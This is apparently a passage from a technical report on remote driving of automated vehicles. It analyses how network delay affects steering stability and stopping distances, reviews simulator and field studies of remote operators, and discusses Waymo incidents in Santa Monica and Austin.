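Braking takes one command, but steering is a continuous loop in which the driver sees an error, corrects it and looks again. Suppose a car is 1 m to the right of the lane's centre, and every half second the remote operator moves it sideways by the full error on the screen. With a current picture, one correction centres the car. If the picture is half a second old, the car reaches the centre but the screen still shows it 1 m to the right, so the operator moves it another metre to the left. Its positions, in metres to the right of the centre, are

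$$1,\ 0,\ -1,\ -1,\ 0,\ 1,\ 1,\ 0,\ \ldots$$

and the weaving never stops. An operator who corrects only half the displayed error gets $1,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ -0.25,\ -0.25,\ -0.125,\ 0$, and the car settles.

The gain, $g$, is the fraction of the error that the operator corrects at each step. With the delay, each new position is $y_{n+1} = y_n - g\,y_{n-1}$, and the swings die out only if $g$ is below 1. Without the delay, they would die out for any gain below 2. An operator who sees a delayed picture therefore has to steer more gently, which takes longer to correct an error.

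Gábor Orosz's group at the University of Michigan, working with Toyota, calculated the limits for a more realistic car. Ji, Avedisov and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of latency on teleoperated driving maneuvers*, used a model in which the controller steers in response to two errors, the car's heading and its sideways position. Their delay $\tau$ runs round the whole loop, including the time the remote operator or computer needs to respond. They found that speed and delay affect stability only through a single number,

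$$\hat\tau = \frac{v\tau}{l},$$

where $l$ is the wheelbase, the distance between the axles. This scaled delay is the number of wheelbases the car travels before a correction takes effect. A car at 2.73 m/s with a delay of 0.4 seconds follows exactly the same path as one at 5.46 m/s with a delay of 0.2 seconds. Hence their practical rule: if the delay doubles, halve the speed.

For a bend of curvature $\kappa$ (one divided by the radius), the second paper from the group, Ji, Avedisov and colleagues, in *Fundamental Rules of Teleoperated Driving with Network Latency on Curvy Roads*, gives a stability condition that can be written as

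$$\lambda^2 + (p\lambda + q)\,e^{-\lambda\hat\tau} + (l\kappa)^2 = 0.$$

Here $p$ is the gain for heading errors and $q$ the gain for position errors, scaled by the wheelbase. Each solution $\lambda$ describes one way a small error can develop. The error dies out if every solution has a negative real part, and grows if any has a positive one. A larger scaled delay narrows the range of gains for which the error dies out.

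On a straight road, the controller removes errors fastest with a heading gain of $p \approx 0.46/\hat\tau$ and a position gain of $q \approx 0.079/\hat\tau^2$, where $\hat\tau$ is the scaled delay. If the scaled delay doubles, the heading gain should therefore be halved and the position gain quartered. A controller tuned this way remains stable until the delay or the speed reaches about 2.5 times its design value, but the vehicle weaves badly before that.

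Bends reduce the margin. Ji and colleagues simulated a car with a 2.73 m wheelbase, a delay of half a second and fixed gains:

| Speed | Scaled delay | Straight road | Circle of 5 m radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.73 m/s (9.8 km/h) | 0.5 | Settles | Settles |
| 5.46 m/s (19.7 km/h) | 1.0 | Weaves, then settles | Never settles |

A system that passes a test on a straight road can still fail at a tight corner. Variation in the delay matters more at higher speeds. In a simulated car park with an average delay of 0.46 seconds, Ji and colleagues tried two random delay patterns from a badly overloaded network. The car took nearly the same path with both patterns at speeds up to 3 m/s, but very different paths at speeds up to 6 m/s.

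A simulation with a camera in the loop supports the theory. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) had a remote computer keep a car in its lane at 30 km/h using delayed video, with no human involved. They made 30 runs for each combination of delays. The delays in the table are in addition to about 62 ms for the video and 8–10 ms for commands.

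| Added video delay | Added command delay | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0 ms | 100% |
| 75 ms | 0 ms | 93% |
| 150 ms | 0 ms | 50% |
| 225 ms | 0 ms | 37% |
| 150 ms | 75 ms | 30% |
| 225 ms | 100 ms | 10% |

The car handled up to 75 ms of added delay but failed quickly beyond that, swinging as the theory predicts. Adding 225 ms had much the same effect whether all of the delay was in the video (11 runs completed) or a third of it was in the commands (9 runs completed). This fits the theory, in which only the total delay around the loop matters. The thresholds are a poor guide to other systems because this controller had little margin for error. Even without added delay, it strayed 2.3 m or more from the reference path 5% of the time.

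Unlike a fixed-gain controller, a human driver can look ahead, steer more gently after noticing the delay, or pause to see the result of a correction. How well drivers do this has to be measured in experiments, but they still have to trade off gentle steering against quick correction. Testouri and colleagues considered their car, which responded slowly to steering, safe only below 20 km/h.

### A reaction that never crosses the network

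An on-board system also needs time to sense, compute and brake, but it doesn't have to send anything over a mobile link. The research system in *REACT* (2025) calculates collision risk on a small computer in the vehicle and took 35–50 ms on average to respond. This includes the calculation and the warning, but not the build-up of brake force. Even if the whole reaction took half a second, ten times the upper figure, a car at 50 km/h would stop in 21.8 m, about half the remote driver's 42.6 m.

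If the child steps out eight metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h, the car needs 5.3 m just to brake. That leaves 0.32 seconds to react and start braking, which is less than the Luxembourg system's delay alone. With an on-board system that takes half a second to react, the car would hit the child at 16 km/h. With a quick driver in the seat, who reacts in 0.65 seconds, it would hit the child at 22 km/h. If the same driver were at a remote desk with half a second of delay, the car would hit the child at 30 km/h, before braking began. With a slower driver, who takes 1.5 seconds to react, the impact would be at 30 km/h whether the driver was remote or on board.

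A similar real case occurred on January 23, 2026, when a nine-year-old ran out between stopped cars near a school in Santa Monica, into the path of a driverless Waymo car travelling at 17 mph. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked to under 6 mph before it hit her, while a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph in the company's model. The child had minor injuries.

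Assuming a constant deceleration of 6.5 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.9 m, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.4 m. By this rough estimate, the model driver began braking about 2.5 m, or 0.3 seconds, later than the car did. At 17 mph, the car covers the remaining 1.4 m in 0.19 seconds, which is about how long the picture alone took to reach the screen in Luxembourg. If the model driver had been driving remotely with that much added delay, there would have been no room left to brake, and the car would have hit the child at 17 mph.

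The comparison depends on Waymo's own driver model, and the federal investigators' account, the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), is preliminary. It records that after the collision, a remote assistance agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the curb, tasks that a delay of tenths of a second would not have affected.

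### How far lower speed and longer gaps can compensate

A remote driver can compensate for delay by slowing down and keeping further back, provided that hazards are visible from far enough away. A stationary queue, a closed lane or a parked lorry stays where it is, so the clear-distance formula gives a speed from which the car can stop. A sharp bend is on the map, so the driver can take it more slowly.

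A remote driver can allow for a vehicle ahead braking hard by lengthening the gap by the distance covered during the delay. The original text of UN Regulation No. 157, which the legal site Lexploria reproduces, requires an automated lane-keeping system at 50 km/h to stay at least 1.5 seconds, or 20.8 m, behind the vehicle in front. With half a second of delay, a remote driver would need 27.8 m to keep the same margin.

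But a driver in the next lane can pull into that gap, and the remote driver then no longer controls the distance. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, reconstructed 38 near-crashes involving such cut-ins from recordings of ordinary American drivers. They replaced each driver's braking with that of the regulation's "competent and careful" driver model. The model generally braked later than the real drivers had, and it crashed in three cases where they had not. Network delay would make a remote driver brake later still, and more drivers may pull in if the gap is longer.

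Lower speed helps any kind of driver with a hazard that appears at close range. By the same constant-braking calculation, the Waymo car in Santa Monica would have stopped before reaching the child if it had been driving at 15 mph, the limit in the school zone that ended about 40 feet before the crash site. A remote driver would have to go much slower. With half a second of delay and a 1.5-second reaction, the car could be going no faster than 13 km/h to stop within eight metres, and no faster than 5 km/h, a walking pace, to stop for a child three metres ahead. A remote driver could keep to walking pace in a depot or along a row of cones, but on an ordinary street a child could step out from behind any parked car, so the whole trip would have to be that slow.

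## What driving experiments show about delay

The calculations above assume a fixed reaction time and steering method, but real drivers can adapt to a delay. Experiments can test how much adapting helps, and several research groups have looked for a delay beyond which it no longer helps. An often-quoted limit is 300 ms.

### Where the 300 ms limit comes from

A common source for the figure is a simulator study that Neumeier and five colleagues published in 2019. They recruited 28 licensed drivers, about 27 years old on average, who had never driven remotely. Each sat at a steering wheel in front of three monitors and drove along a winding road, zigzagged between pylons and parked, with no other traffic. The researchers added 0, 150 or 300 ms of delay in each direction, for a round-trip total of 0, 300 or 600 ms. The simulator itself added about 67 ms more.

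| Median result | No added delay | 300 ms round trip | 600 ms round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed between pylons (km/h) | 20.1 | 17.9 | 14.9 |
| Largest steering angle between pylons | 24° | 28° | 35° (the maximum) |
| Speed on the winding road (km/h) | 38.3 | 34.6 | 31.4 |
| Spread of lane position on the winding road (m) | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| Speed while parking (km/h) | 4.3 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
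| Workload, sum of six ratings | 4.5 | 7.5 | 13.0 |

With a delay of 600 ms, the drivers weaved significantly more on both driving courses. At 300 ms, they went significantly slower and steered harder between the pylons, and braked harder on the winding road, but the increase in weaving was not significant. Neither delay had a significant effect on parking. Workload was already higher at 300 ms.

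Neumeier and his colleagues concluded that trained operators might cope with round-trip delays below 300 ms. However, they tested no trained operators, and the shortest steady delay they added was 300 ms. They also wrote that even this delay made driving worse, and that 28 participants were too few for general conclusions. The paper therefore doesn't support a general limit on delay.

Later papers have also changed what the figure means. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) summarises the experiment as showing no significant harm at 150 ms and clear harm at 300 ms. Those are one-way delays, equivalent to round trips of 300 and 600 ms, so the experiment can seem to show both that drivers can handle 300 ms and that they can't.

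*Operating in the Unknown* (Jernberg and Andersson, 2025) lists other delay limits claimed in the literature: performance suffers above 170 ms, a skilled operator can manage 300 ms, 500 ms is acceptable for simple tasks at low speed, and continuous driving is impossible above 700 ms.

Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System*, also found a threshold of 300 ms, using more closely spaced delays. Twenty people drove a simulated double lane change between 30 cones, five times at each of seven command delays from 0 to 900 ms. The researchers report that collisions with cones rose significantly after 300 ms, but the paper contains no significance test for them. In the example runs, the car hit one cone at 300 ms and eight at 400 ms.

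Lim and colleagues tested how far the car strayed from the ideal path. The error was about the same at delays from 0 to 300 ms, 20% higher at 400 ms and 60% higher at 500 ms. It differed significantly from undelayed driving only at delays of 500 ms or more. For this maneuver in this simulator, control probably began to worsen between 300 and 500 ms.

Their drivers also behaved oddly at the longest delay. They took 5.4 seconds to drive the measured section with no delay, 6.6 seconds at 300 ms and only 3.4 seconds at 900 ms. Lim and colleagues think the drivers had given up controlling the car and just wanted to reach the end, which is harmless in a simulator. Some cars went so far off the course that they missed the cones, so a low collision count at a long delay can result from very bad driving.

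Drivers don't always slow down at moderate delays either. *Effects of visual latency on vehicle driving behavior*, by Blissing and Bruzelius, reports a slalom test in which drivers with a delayed picture steered more and left wider safety margins but kept their speed. This is another reason to have the vehicle enforce the speed limit.

### Delay combined with a poor picture

A weak mobile link often both delays and degrades the video. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested this combination in a simulator in Munich with 25 people, mostly from a university, with an average age of 27.5. The route included situations where an automated vehicle might need help, such as construction sites, a broken traffic light, a faulty railway crossing, a box rolling into the road and pedestrians getting off a bus. Each person drove five times. Four drives combined 100 or 300 ms of added delay with video at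 500 or 2,000 kbit/s. The baseline drive had no added delay and video at 9,000 kbit/s.

Even the baseline had a delay of about 413 ms. The researchers call this glass-to-glass latency, but they measured it from a steering input to the resulting change on the screen, so it is closer to total system delay. The other drives therefore had delays of roughly 510 and 710 ms. Because no drive had a shorter delay than the baseline, the experiment can't show how much the first 413 ms impaired driving.

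The effects on driving were small or uncertain:

- Average speeds were around 20–23 km/h in the four degraded conditions, and neither delay nor bitrate changed them significantly. Only the worst combination was significantly slower than the baseline.
- With 300 ms of added delay and 2,000 kbit/s, speed was equivalent to the baseline within 2 km/h. With 500 kbit/s, it was not.
- Drivers reversed the direction of steering more often at the longer delay, a sign that they were making more corrections.
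- The estimated crash rate was 2.29 times as high at 300 ms of added delay as at 100 ms, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.69 to 7.55.

At the lower bitrate, that estimate corresponds to about 7 crashes in 25 drives at the shorter delay and 16 at the longer one. The interval ranges from a third fewer crashes at the longer delay to more than seven times as many. The result is not statistically significant, but that is not evidence that the extra 200 ms was safe.

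Workload ratings hardly differed between the four degraded conditions, but mental demand and effort were significantly higher in the worst condition than in the baseline. The paper gives no ratings of perceived safety.

Trautmannsheimer and colleagues found no reliable interaction between delay and picture quality in the driving measures, and they advise designers to treat the two as largely independent. The crash data are too sparse to support that advice. The interaction estimate for crashes was 1.09, where 1 means no interaction, but its confidence interval ran from 0.21 to 5.73. The combined effect of delay and poor picture quality could therefore be several times worse or several times better than their separate effects suggest.

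Heart measurements did show a significant interaction between delay and picture quality. According to the researchers, a longer delay or a poorer picture raised the heart rate by 12–14 beats a minute, and both together raised it hardly more than either alone. But the published numbers conflict. For the same reference condition, one model gives 66 beats a minute and another gives 0.65 seconds between beats, which would be 92 a minute. In the second model, the heart also slows as delay increases. These data therefore don't establish how the effects of delay and a poor picture combine.

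An earlier Munich experiment, which Trautmannsheimer and colleagues summarise, varied only the picture quality. Strong compression lengthened reaction times significantly, while milder compression lowered the drivers' opinion of the picture without slowing their reactions. At least for stopping distance, a slower reaction to a blurred picture adds to the effect of the delay, because both lengthen the time before braking.

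### Sudden hazards and trained operators

Jernberg and Andersson, of the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute, describe three simulator experiments with sudden hazards. The 114 participants drove in a town and on faster rural roads, with five hazards in each setting. One was a child running out from behind a bus. The delay ranged from 74 to 289 ms, and the researchers told only 26 of the drivers about it. Of the others, just three mentioned a delay, and two of those raced competitively in simulators.

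In two of the experiments, drivers rated their control significantly lower at a delay of 289 ms, but their measured driving differed little and they had no more major accidents than at shorter delays.

The same hazards returned on every lap, so this result is weaker support for remote driving than it seems. One participant recalled, "I hit the brakes everywhere I knew a car could come." A driver who expects the child is already slowing down, so another 200 ms of delay matters little. For a driver who doesn't expect the child, the stopping formula still applies. At 50 km/h, 200 ms adds 2.8 m, enough to turn a stop just short of the child into an impact at 22 km/h. This would barely change averages over a whole drive.

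In a fourth experiment, 18 people in a laboratory drove a real vehicle on a test track 36 km away. They followed a path, drove a slalom, reversed to a simulated loading dock and parked, at delays of 155, 295 and 495 ms. In preliminary results, they reported significantly more mental demand and effort at the longest delay. Some blamed wind at the track for making the vehicle harder to control, much as people in the simulators had blamed tiredness, stiff brakes or sensitive steering. Remote operators evidently can't be relied on to recognise a delay, so the station has to measure and display it.

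*Human Responses to Network Latency in Level 4 Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the suggestion that trained operators can handle a 300 ms delay. Six trained staff members drove a simulated vehicle for 51 volunteer passengers while another car cut in. Each passenger experienced both a good network, with a round trip below 50 ms, and a bad one, with an average round trip of 300 ms, jitter of 100 ms either way and 2% packet loss.

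On the bad network, the share of large steering inputs rose from 55% to 76%. Lane departures in the minute before the other car cut in rose from 14.7 to 23.8, so even routine driving became less steady. The count on the good network is so high that the simulator probably registered every touch of a lane marking. The experiment can't separate the effect of delay from the effects of jitter and lost packets. Han and colleagues chose these measures from 1,422 candidates because they distinguished the two networks well, which tends to exaggerate the differences. They don't report reaction times or collisions for the cut-in itself.

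The passengers' heart rhythms showed more stress during the cut-in when the network was bad. The researchers call this "trust decay", although stress during a near miss is not necessarily a loss of trust. In Neumeier's study, drivers directly rated their confidence that they could drive passengers remotely. The median fell from 2 to 0.5 on a five-point scale after they had tried remote driving.

### Constant and varying delay

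A driver can learn to compensate for a constant delay by steering earlier, but when the delay keeps changing, so does the right moment to steer. Liu, Kwak and colleagues tested this in *Investigating Remote Driving over the LTE Network* (2017) with 11 people and a one-tenth-scale car. They compared driving with no added delay, with a random delay averaging 95 ms, and with a constant delay of 358 ms, the longest they had measured on a real 4G network.

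| | Lap time | Lane errors |
|---|---|---|
| No added delay | 1 | 1 |
| Constant, 358 ms | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| Random, average 95 ms | 2 times | 3 times |

The random delay impaired driving more than the constant delay, even though it was much shorter on average. Some drivers began to move a little, then stop and wait to see the result. Errors fell from lap to lap under the constant delay as people adapted, but stayed high under the random delay.

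The small car's speed and wheelbase were both a tenth of those of a full-size car at 30 km/h, so it travelled the same number of wheelbases during the delay. According to the stability theory above, the steering problem is therefore about the same. The results do not carry over to braking, because braking distance does not shrink in the same proportion.

Neumeier and his colleagues could not confirm that varying delay is worse than constant delay. Their drivers followed a country road where the added round-trip delay varied by section between 0 and 500 ms. They weaved significantly more than on the winding road with no added delay, but not significantly more than with a constant 300 or 600 ms. The comparison is weak because the two roads differed, and people drove the one with varying delay at 53 km/h. The delay was also steady within each section, whereas in the small-car experiment it changed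 continually. Drivers may be able to adapt to a few long stretches of different delay but not to continual changes.

Liu and colleagues recommend buffering the video to even out the delay, which makes steering easier but delays braking. Raising an average delay of 95 ms to a constant 358 ms adds 2.2 m to the stopping distance at 30 km/h. Buffering would probably help a remote driver following a row of cones, but for one passing parked cars, where a child might step out, the longer stopping distance could outweigh the easier steering.

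### A computer in place of the driver

Khalil and Kwon's lane-keeping tests, described above, show how one piece of software fails under delay. The share of completed runs seemed to collapse once the added video delay exceeded 75 ms, but this result doesn't show how much delay people can tolerate.

Lane departures rose from 0.4 per run with no added delay to 4 at 75 ms, 15 at 150 ms and 22 at 225 ms. Nearly every run still finished at 75 ms, so a delay limit based only on completed runs would be too high.

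Counting only the completed runs also distorts the measured steering error. With 225 ms of added video delay, the car strayed 9.3 m or more from the reference path 5% of the time. With 150 ms of video delay and 75 ms of command delay, that distance was 4.6 m, even though fewer runs finished. Khalil and Kwon explain that the worst runs ended in crashes and so were left out of the calculation.

### What a predictive display can and cannot show

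A predictive display is designed to hide the delay. The station has the car's last reported speed and the commands it has sent since, so it can calculate where the car will be when the next command takes effect. At 30 km/h with half a second of delay, that is 4.2 m ahead of the position shown in the video. The display can draw this predicted position on the video or shift the whole image to match. Drivers can then steer by the predicted position and should overcorrect less.

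Neumeier and his colleagues cite a comparison of display methods by Frederic Chucholowski, which found that prediction can help with delay. Graf, Abdelrahman and colleagues, some of them at BMW, developed an overlay called the Predictive Corridor and tested it with 32 people. Han and colleagues also recommend predictive displays but have not yet tested them.

The 2019 results suggest an upper limit on the benefit of a predictive display, because a perfect prediction would let people drive as if there were no delay. With 600 ms of delay, it could have raised the median speed between the pylons from 15 to 20 km/h and cut the workload score from 13 to 4.5. It would have helped little in parking, where delay had no significant effect. A real display would achieve less, since its predictions are wrong when the tires slip or the delay suddenly changes.

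None of this helps the remote driver see the child behind the digger any sooner. In the Luxembourg system, the picture takes 193 ms to reach the screen, and until then the station has no information about the child. The display can move the digger to its predicted position, but it can't draw a child who hasn't yet appeared in the video. It can extend the path of a pedestrian who is already crossing, as long as that person doesn't stop or turn back. Software in the car could detect the child and send a warning ahead of the video, but a car with such software could brake without waiting for the remote driver.

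### What carries over to public roads

The reported limits are hard to compare because researchers count delay differently. The table shows what a figure at or near 300 ms means in five of the studies.

| Study | What the figure measures | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| Neumeier, 2019 experiment | Delay added to the round trip | About 367 ms |
| Trautmannsheimer and colleagues | Delay added to a system that already takes 413 ms | About 713 ms |
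| Lim and colleagues | Delay added to commands | 300 ms plus the simulator's own delay |
| Jernberg and Andersson | Whole round trip | 289 ms in simulators, 295 ms in the real vehicle |
| Han and colleagues | Average network round trip | 300 ms plus the simulator's own delay |

Whether a limit applies to network delay or total delay can decide whether a system passes. The Luxembourg car had a total delay of 499 ms, of which about 25 ms was network delay, so it would meet a 300 ms limit on network delay but fail the same limit on total delay.

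The test conditions could make delay look more or less harmful than it is. Most participants were new to remote driving, and practice might make them better at steering with a delay. But they couldn't hurt anyone, many drove on empty roads, speeds were mostly below 40 km/h, and most of the experiments kept the delay steady, while delay on real networks varies. The real-vehicle test avoids some of these problems, but it had 18 drivers and no traffic.

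The findings on steering probably carry over best, at least in the direction of the effect. In several experiments, drivers with a longer delay made more corrections or weaved more, as the theory predicts. In the 2019 study, delay had little effect on slow parking, which supports remote driving in a depot more than on a street. The exact thresholds are much less likely to carry over, since they shifted with the task, speed and measure.

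The experiments add little to the stopping calculation for sudden hazards. The three Swedish simulator experiments had 114 drivers in total, who met the same hazards on every lap. A better test would surprise each driver only once. If a hazard caught out 10% of drivers without delay and 20% with it, researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

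## What a remote person cannot see or learn in time

In most of the delay experiments, people drove from the start of the test, so they knew which road they were on and what the traffic around them had just been doing. A remote operator who answers a call from a driverless car has to learn this from a screen.

### What the screen leaves out

In *Driving from a Distance*, Tener and Lanir (2022) observed remote operation sessions and interviewed 14 experts. They traced most of the difficulties to the operator's physical separation from the vehicle and sorted them all into six groups: missing physical sensations, the limits of perception and thinking, poor video and communication, dealing with people at the scene, impaired visibility, and missing sound. A better network would directly improve only the video and communication.

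People who drive remotely for a living describe similar losses. *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?* (Hardin, Salvini and colleagues) draws on questionnaires from 16 of them at five companies and interviews with four. The sample is small, but all the drivers had finished their company's training, so the difficulties they report remain after training.

A fixed camera limits what the operator can see. At a T-junction, a driver in the vehicle can lean forward to see past a parked van, but a remote driver can't move the camera to do the same, and the remote drivers found these junctions difficult. Wide-angle lenses show more of the scene but distort it. In some other situations, the cameras give a better view than the driver's seat because the operator can see all round the vehicle with little head movement.

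Distance and speed are harder to judge on a flat screen, especially without the feeling of acceleration. An operator who misjudges them may accept too small a gap in oncoming traffic or brake too late for a queue. One driver said the brain needs up to six months to adjust.

Small objects lose detail even before the video is compressed. A camera with a 110° view and an image 1,920 pixels wide captures about 17 pixels per degree. A child's head, roughly 15 cm wide, covers about three pixels at 50 metres. A person with normal eyesight in the camera's position could distinguish about ten points across it. Compression removes more detail, and in the earlier Munich experiment strong compression also slowed people's reactions.

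Without sound, the operator may not notice an ambulance until it comes into view. The drivers had mixed opinions about audio, but three found it useful.

An operator also can't feel the vehicle brake, slide or roll. Truck operators wanted an alert when a vehicle starts to roll, because the movement is hard to see on camera. How much this loss matters probably depends on speed. The German Aerospace Center's *Remote Driving* (2025) describes a joint study with Delft University of Technology in which simulated motion brought no measurable benefit in slow driving. But sideways acceleration rises with the square of the speed, so in the same bend it is nine times as strong at 60 km/h as at 20 km/h. The study therefore doesn't show whether motion feedback would help with a burst tyre or ice on a fast road.

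### Understanding a scene without its history

Situation awareness is a person's working knowledge of what is going on around them. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. A driver approaching a stopped school bus perceives flashing red lights, understands that children are getting on, and anticipates that one may run across the road. A mistake at one level carries over to the next, so a driver who doesn't notice the lights has less reason to expect a child.

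A driver sometimes needs to know about things that are no longer visible. If a cyclist rides behind a parked lorry, a driver who saw this expects the cyclist to come out at the other end. An operator who joins five seconds later would see only the lorry, even if the video were perfect and had no delay.

One of the remote drivers told Hardin and colleagues that they couldn't imagine wanting to change drivers mid-trip, because getting oriented takes time. Drivers also considered local knowledge essential, because they then knew where to expect pedestrians, difficult junctions or a weak signal.

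In 2017, Lu and colleagues showed people videos of a three-lane road and asked them to reproduce the positions of the cars. People needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do this well, and at least 20 seconds to judge the cars' relative speeds.

Operators understand a situation faster when the vehicle reports what went wrong. In field trials by Scholtz and colleagues in 2004, operators of semi-autonomous vehicles needed about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the vehicle reported that its plan had failed, but 162 seconds when it requested help without giving a cause.

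### How long a takeover takes

Most takeover studies concern people in the driver's seat. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Urgent situations generally made people respond faster, and mentally demanding side tasks slowed them down.

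A driver can take the wheel before fully understanding the traffic. The UK government's *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge* cites response times of 3 to 20 seconds in studies of drivers who have to regain awareness after a takeover request. These drivers could hear the traffic, feel the car move and look out of the window, so a remote operator will probably need longer.

In *Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles* (2024), a Newcastle University team timed remote drivers of a real 40-tonne automated truck that carried goods between two industrial sites in north-east England. In one condition the drivers watched the screens throughout, and in the other they read on a tablet until the truck needed a decision or a takeover.

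| Average time after the request | Watching | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| First movement or spoken response | 2.9 s | 8.2 s |
| Decision, or start of remote driving | 6.1 s | 10.3 s |

Reading on a tablet delayed the remote drivers' first response by 5.3 seconds and their decision by 4.2 seconds, so all of the delay arose before the first response. Some of it was the time needed to put down the tablet. Few trained remote drivers were available, so the averages are rough. The conditions were also favourable, since the truck followed a fixed route and stopped before it handed over control.

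### From the vehicle's request to a useful answer

Before a remote operator can answer, the vehicle has to detect that it needs help, wait for a free operator and open a connection. The operator then has to get oriented and decide, and the answer has to travel back. The table combines the Newcastle times with the equipment delays from Luxembourg. It leaves out any time spent detecting the problem, waiting for an operator or opening the connection.

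| Step | Operator already watching | Operator doing something else |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0 s | 0 s |
| Queue | 0 s | 0 s |
| Picture reaches the screen | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Orientation and decision | 6.1 s | 10.3 s |
| Command reaches and moves the vehicle | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| **Total** | **6.6 s** | **10.8 s** |

The zeros for detection time and waiting time are optimistic. Waymo's recalls over construction zones show that detection can fail altogether. If every call takes 30 seconds and the only operator is already handling one, the next vehicle to request help waits 15 seconds on average. Several vehicles may also need help at the same roadworks, and the 23 participants in *Introducing ROADS* had to deal with up to four requests at once.

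If a hazard appears two seconds ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h, it is 17 metres away. The car needs 5.3 metres to stop at the braking rate used earlier, so the brakes have to act within about 1.4 seconds. Even without the equipment and network delays in the table, the operator who is watching would take 6.1 seconds and the other operator 10.3 seconds. In 6.1 seconds the car travels 51 metres.

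This comparison is a little unfair to an operator who is already watching, because the Newcastle drivers were deciding whether a truck should proceed, without an emergency, and braking for a child takes less thought. Someone looking at the right spot might react in 1.5 seconds. The car would then hit the child at 14 km/h if there were no other delay, and at the full 30 km/h if there were another half a second. A faster connection can therefore help an attentive operator a great deal, but it makes almost no difference to one who has yet to learn what is happening.

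The delays that companies report are short compared with these orientation times. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American companies about their remote assistance. Among those that answered the question about delay, average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 ms. May Mobility gave a worst case of 500 ms.

### The trouble with watching all the time

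A company could avoid much of the orientation time by having someone watch every trip, a role Amador and colleagues call remote monitoring. The person only observes, but can switch to assisting or driving if something goes wrong.

People are poor at watching for rare failures because their attention falls during long, uneventful periods, which psychologists call the vigilance problem. In 2019, Waymo recorded 110 disengagements, in which a human took over from the software, over 1.45 million miles in California, or one every 13,200 miles. Someone watching a single car travelling at 20 mph would have waited about 660 hours between them on average. Better software makes the wait longer, so the watcher is less likely to be ready when the software fails. The Newcastle trial compared attentive drivers with distracted ones, and its figure of 6.1 seconds for attentive drivers may be too short for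 someone near the end of a quiet shift.

Watching several vehicles relieves boredom but divides the operator's attention. *What is worse than a back seat driver?* mentions commercial proposals for one person to supervise more than 30 vehicles. An operator who divided their time equally among 30 vehicles would watch each one for two seconds a minute, and would be looking at the right vehicle in only one of every 30 sudden hazards.

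Continuous remote driving seems to cause exhaustion rather than disengagement. When Hardin and colleagues asked about feeling disengaged, one driver answered, "We don't have that sensation. Ever," and others agreed, but they found the work exhausting. In the questionnaire, 69% rated it more stressful than supervising an automated car from the driver's seat, and nobody rated it less stressful. Most never drove for more than two hours at a time and preferred one-hour sessions. Their alertness is therefore not evidence that people who only watch will stay alert.

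### The school bus in Austin

A remote operator can also give a wrong answer when the car has stopped to wait for it. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes such a case in Austin, Texas.

Shortly before 8 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

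The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed the bus, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but nobody was hit.

The remote agent's answer was wrong, but the NTSB has not determined why. Its preliminary account does not identify delay, a poor view or misjudgement as the cause, gives no figures for the delay or the agent's response time, and does not describe what the agent saw on screen. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The NTSB has since added another Austin incident, from March 25, to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

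The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the agent had received outdated information over a slow connection. An ordinary delay is an unlikely explanation. Waymo reported an average delay of 150 ms for its agents in the United States, and four other cars passed the bus between the Waymo car's stop and the agent's answer. A picture 150 ms old would have shown practically the same scene. A frozen picture could have misled the agent, but nothing in the preliminary account indicates that it froze.

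The operator may have had a poor view despite the daylight and clear weather, since flashing lights and the edge of a stop arm can look small on a screen. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because it combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. "No" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are not active. A narrow question saves the operator time, as the trials by Scholtz and colleagues suggest, but it also gives them less reason to study the rest of the scene.

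Five human drivers passed the same bus with a direct view of it, so being there evidently did not ensure that people obeyed the signals. The case is therefore weak evidence that viewing the bus on a screen caused the mistake, and better evidence that a car can get a wrong answer even when it has time to wait for one.

### Whether more cameras and sensors restore the context

Sending more information is an obvious remedy when the operator knows too little. The best support for this comes from *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness* (Schrank, Kaas and colleagues, 2026), in which 37 people acted as remote assistants for an automated shuttle waiting to turn left at a simulated junction. The shuttle could not get information from the traffic light, so the assistant had to find a gap in the oncoming traffic and press a button.

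In half of the conditions, fog cut visibility to 25 metres, a distance an oncoming car at 40 km/h covers in 2.25 seconds. Half of the conditions also had boxes on the video around the relevant road users, representing data from the vehicle's sensors. Fog increased the number of collisions and the boxes reduced it. With the boxes, people performed similarly in fog and in clear weather. They also rated their situation awareness higher and their mental workload lower.

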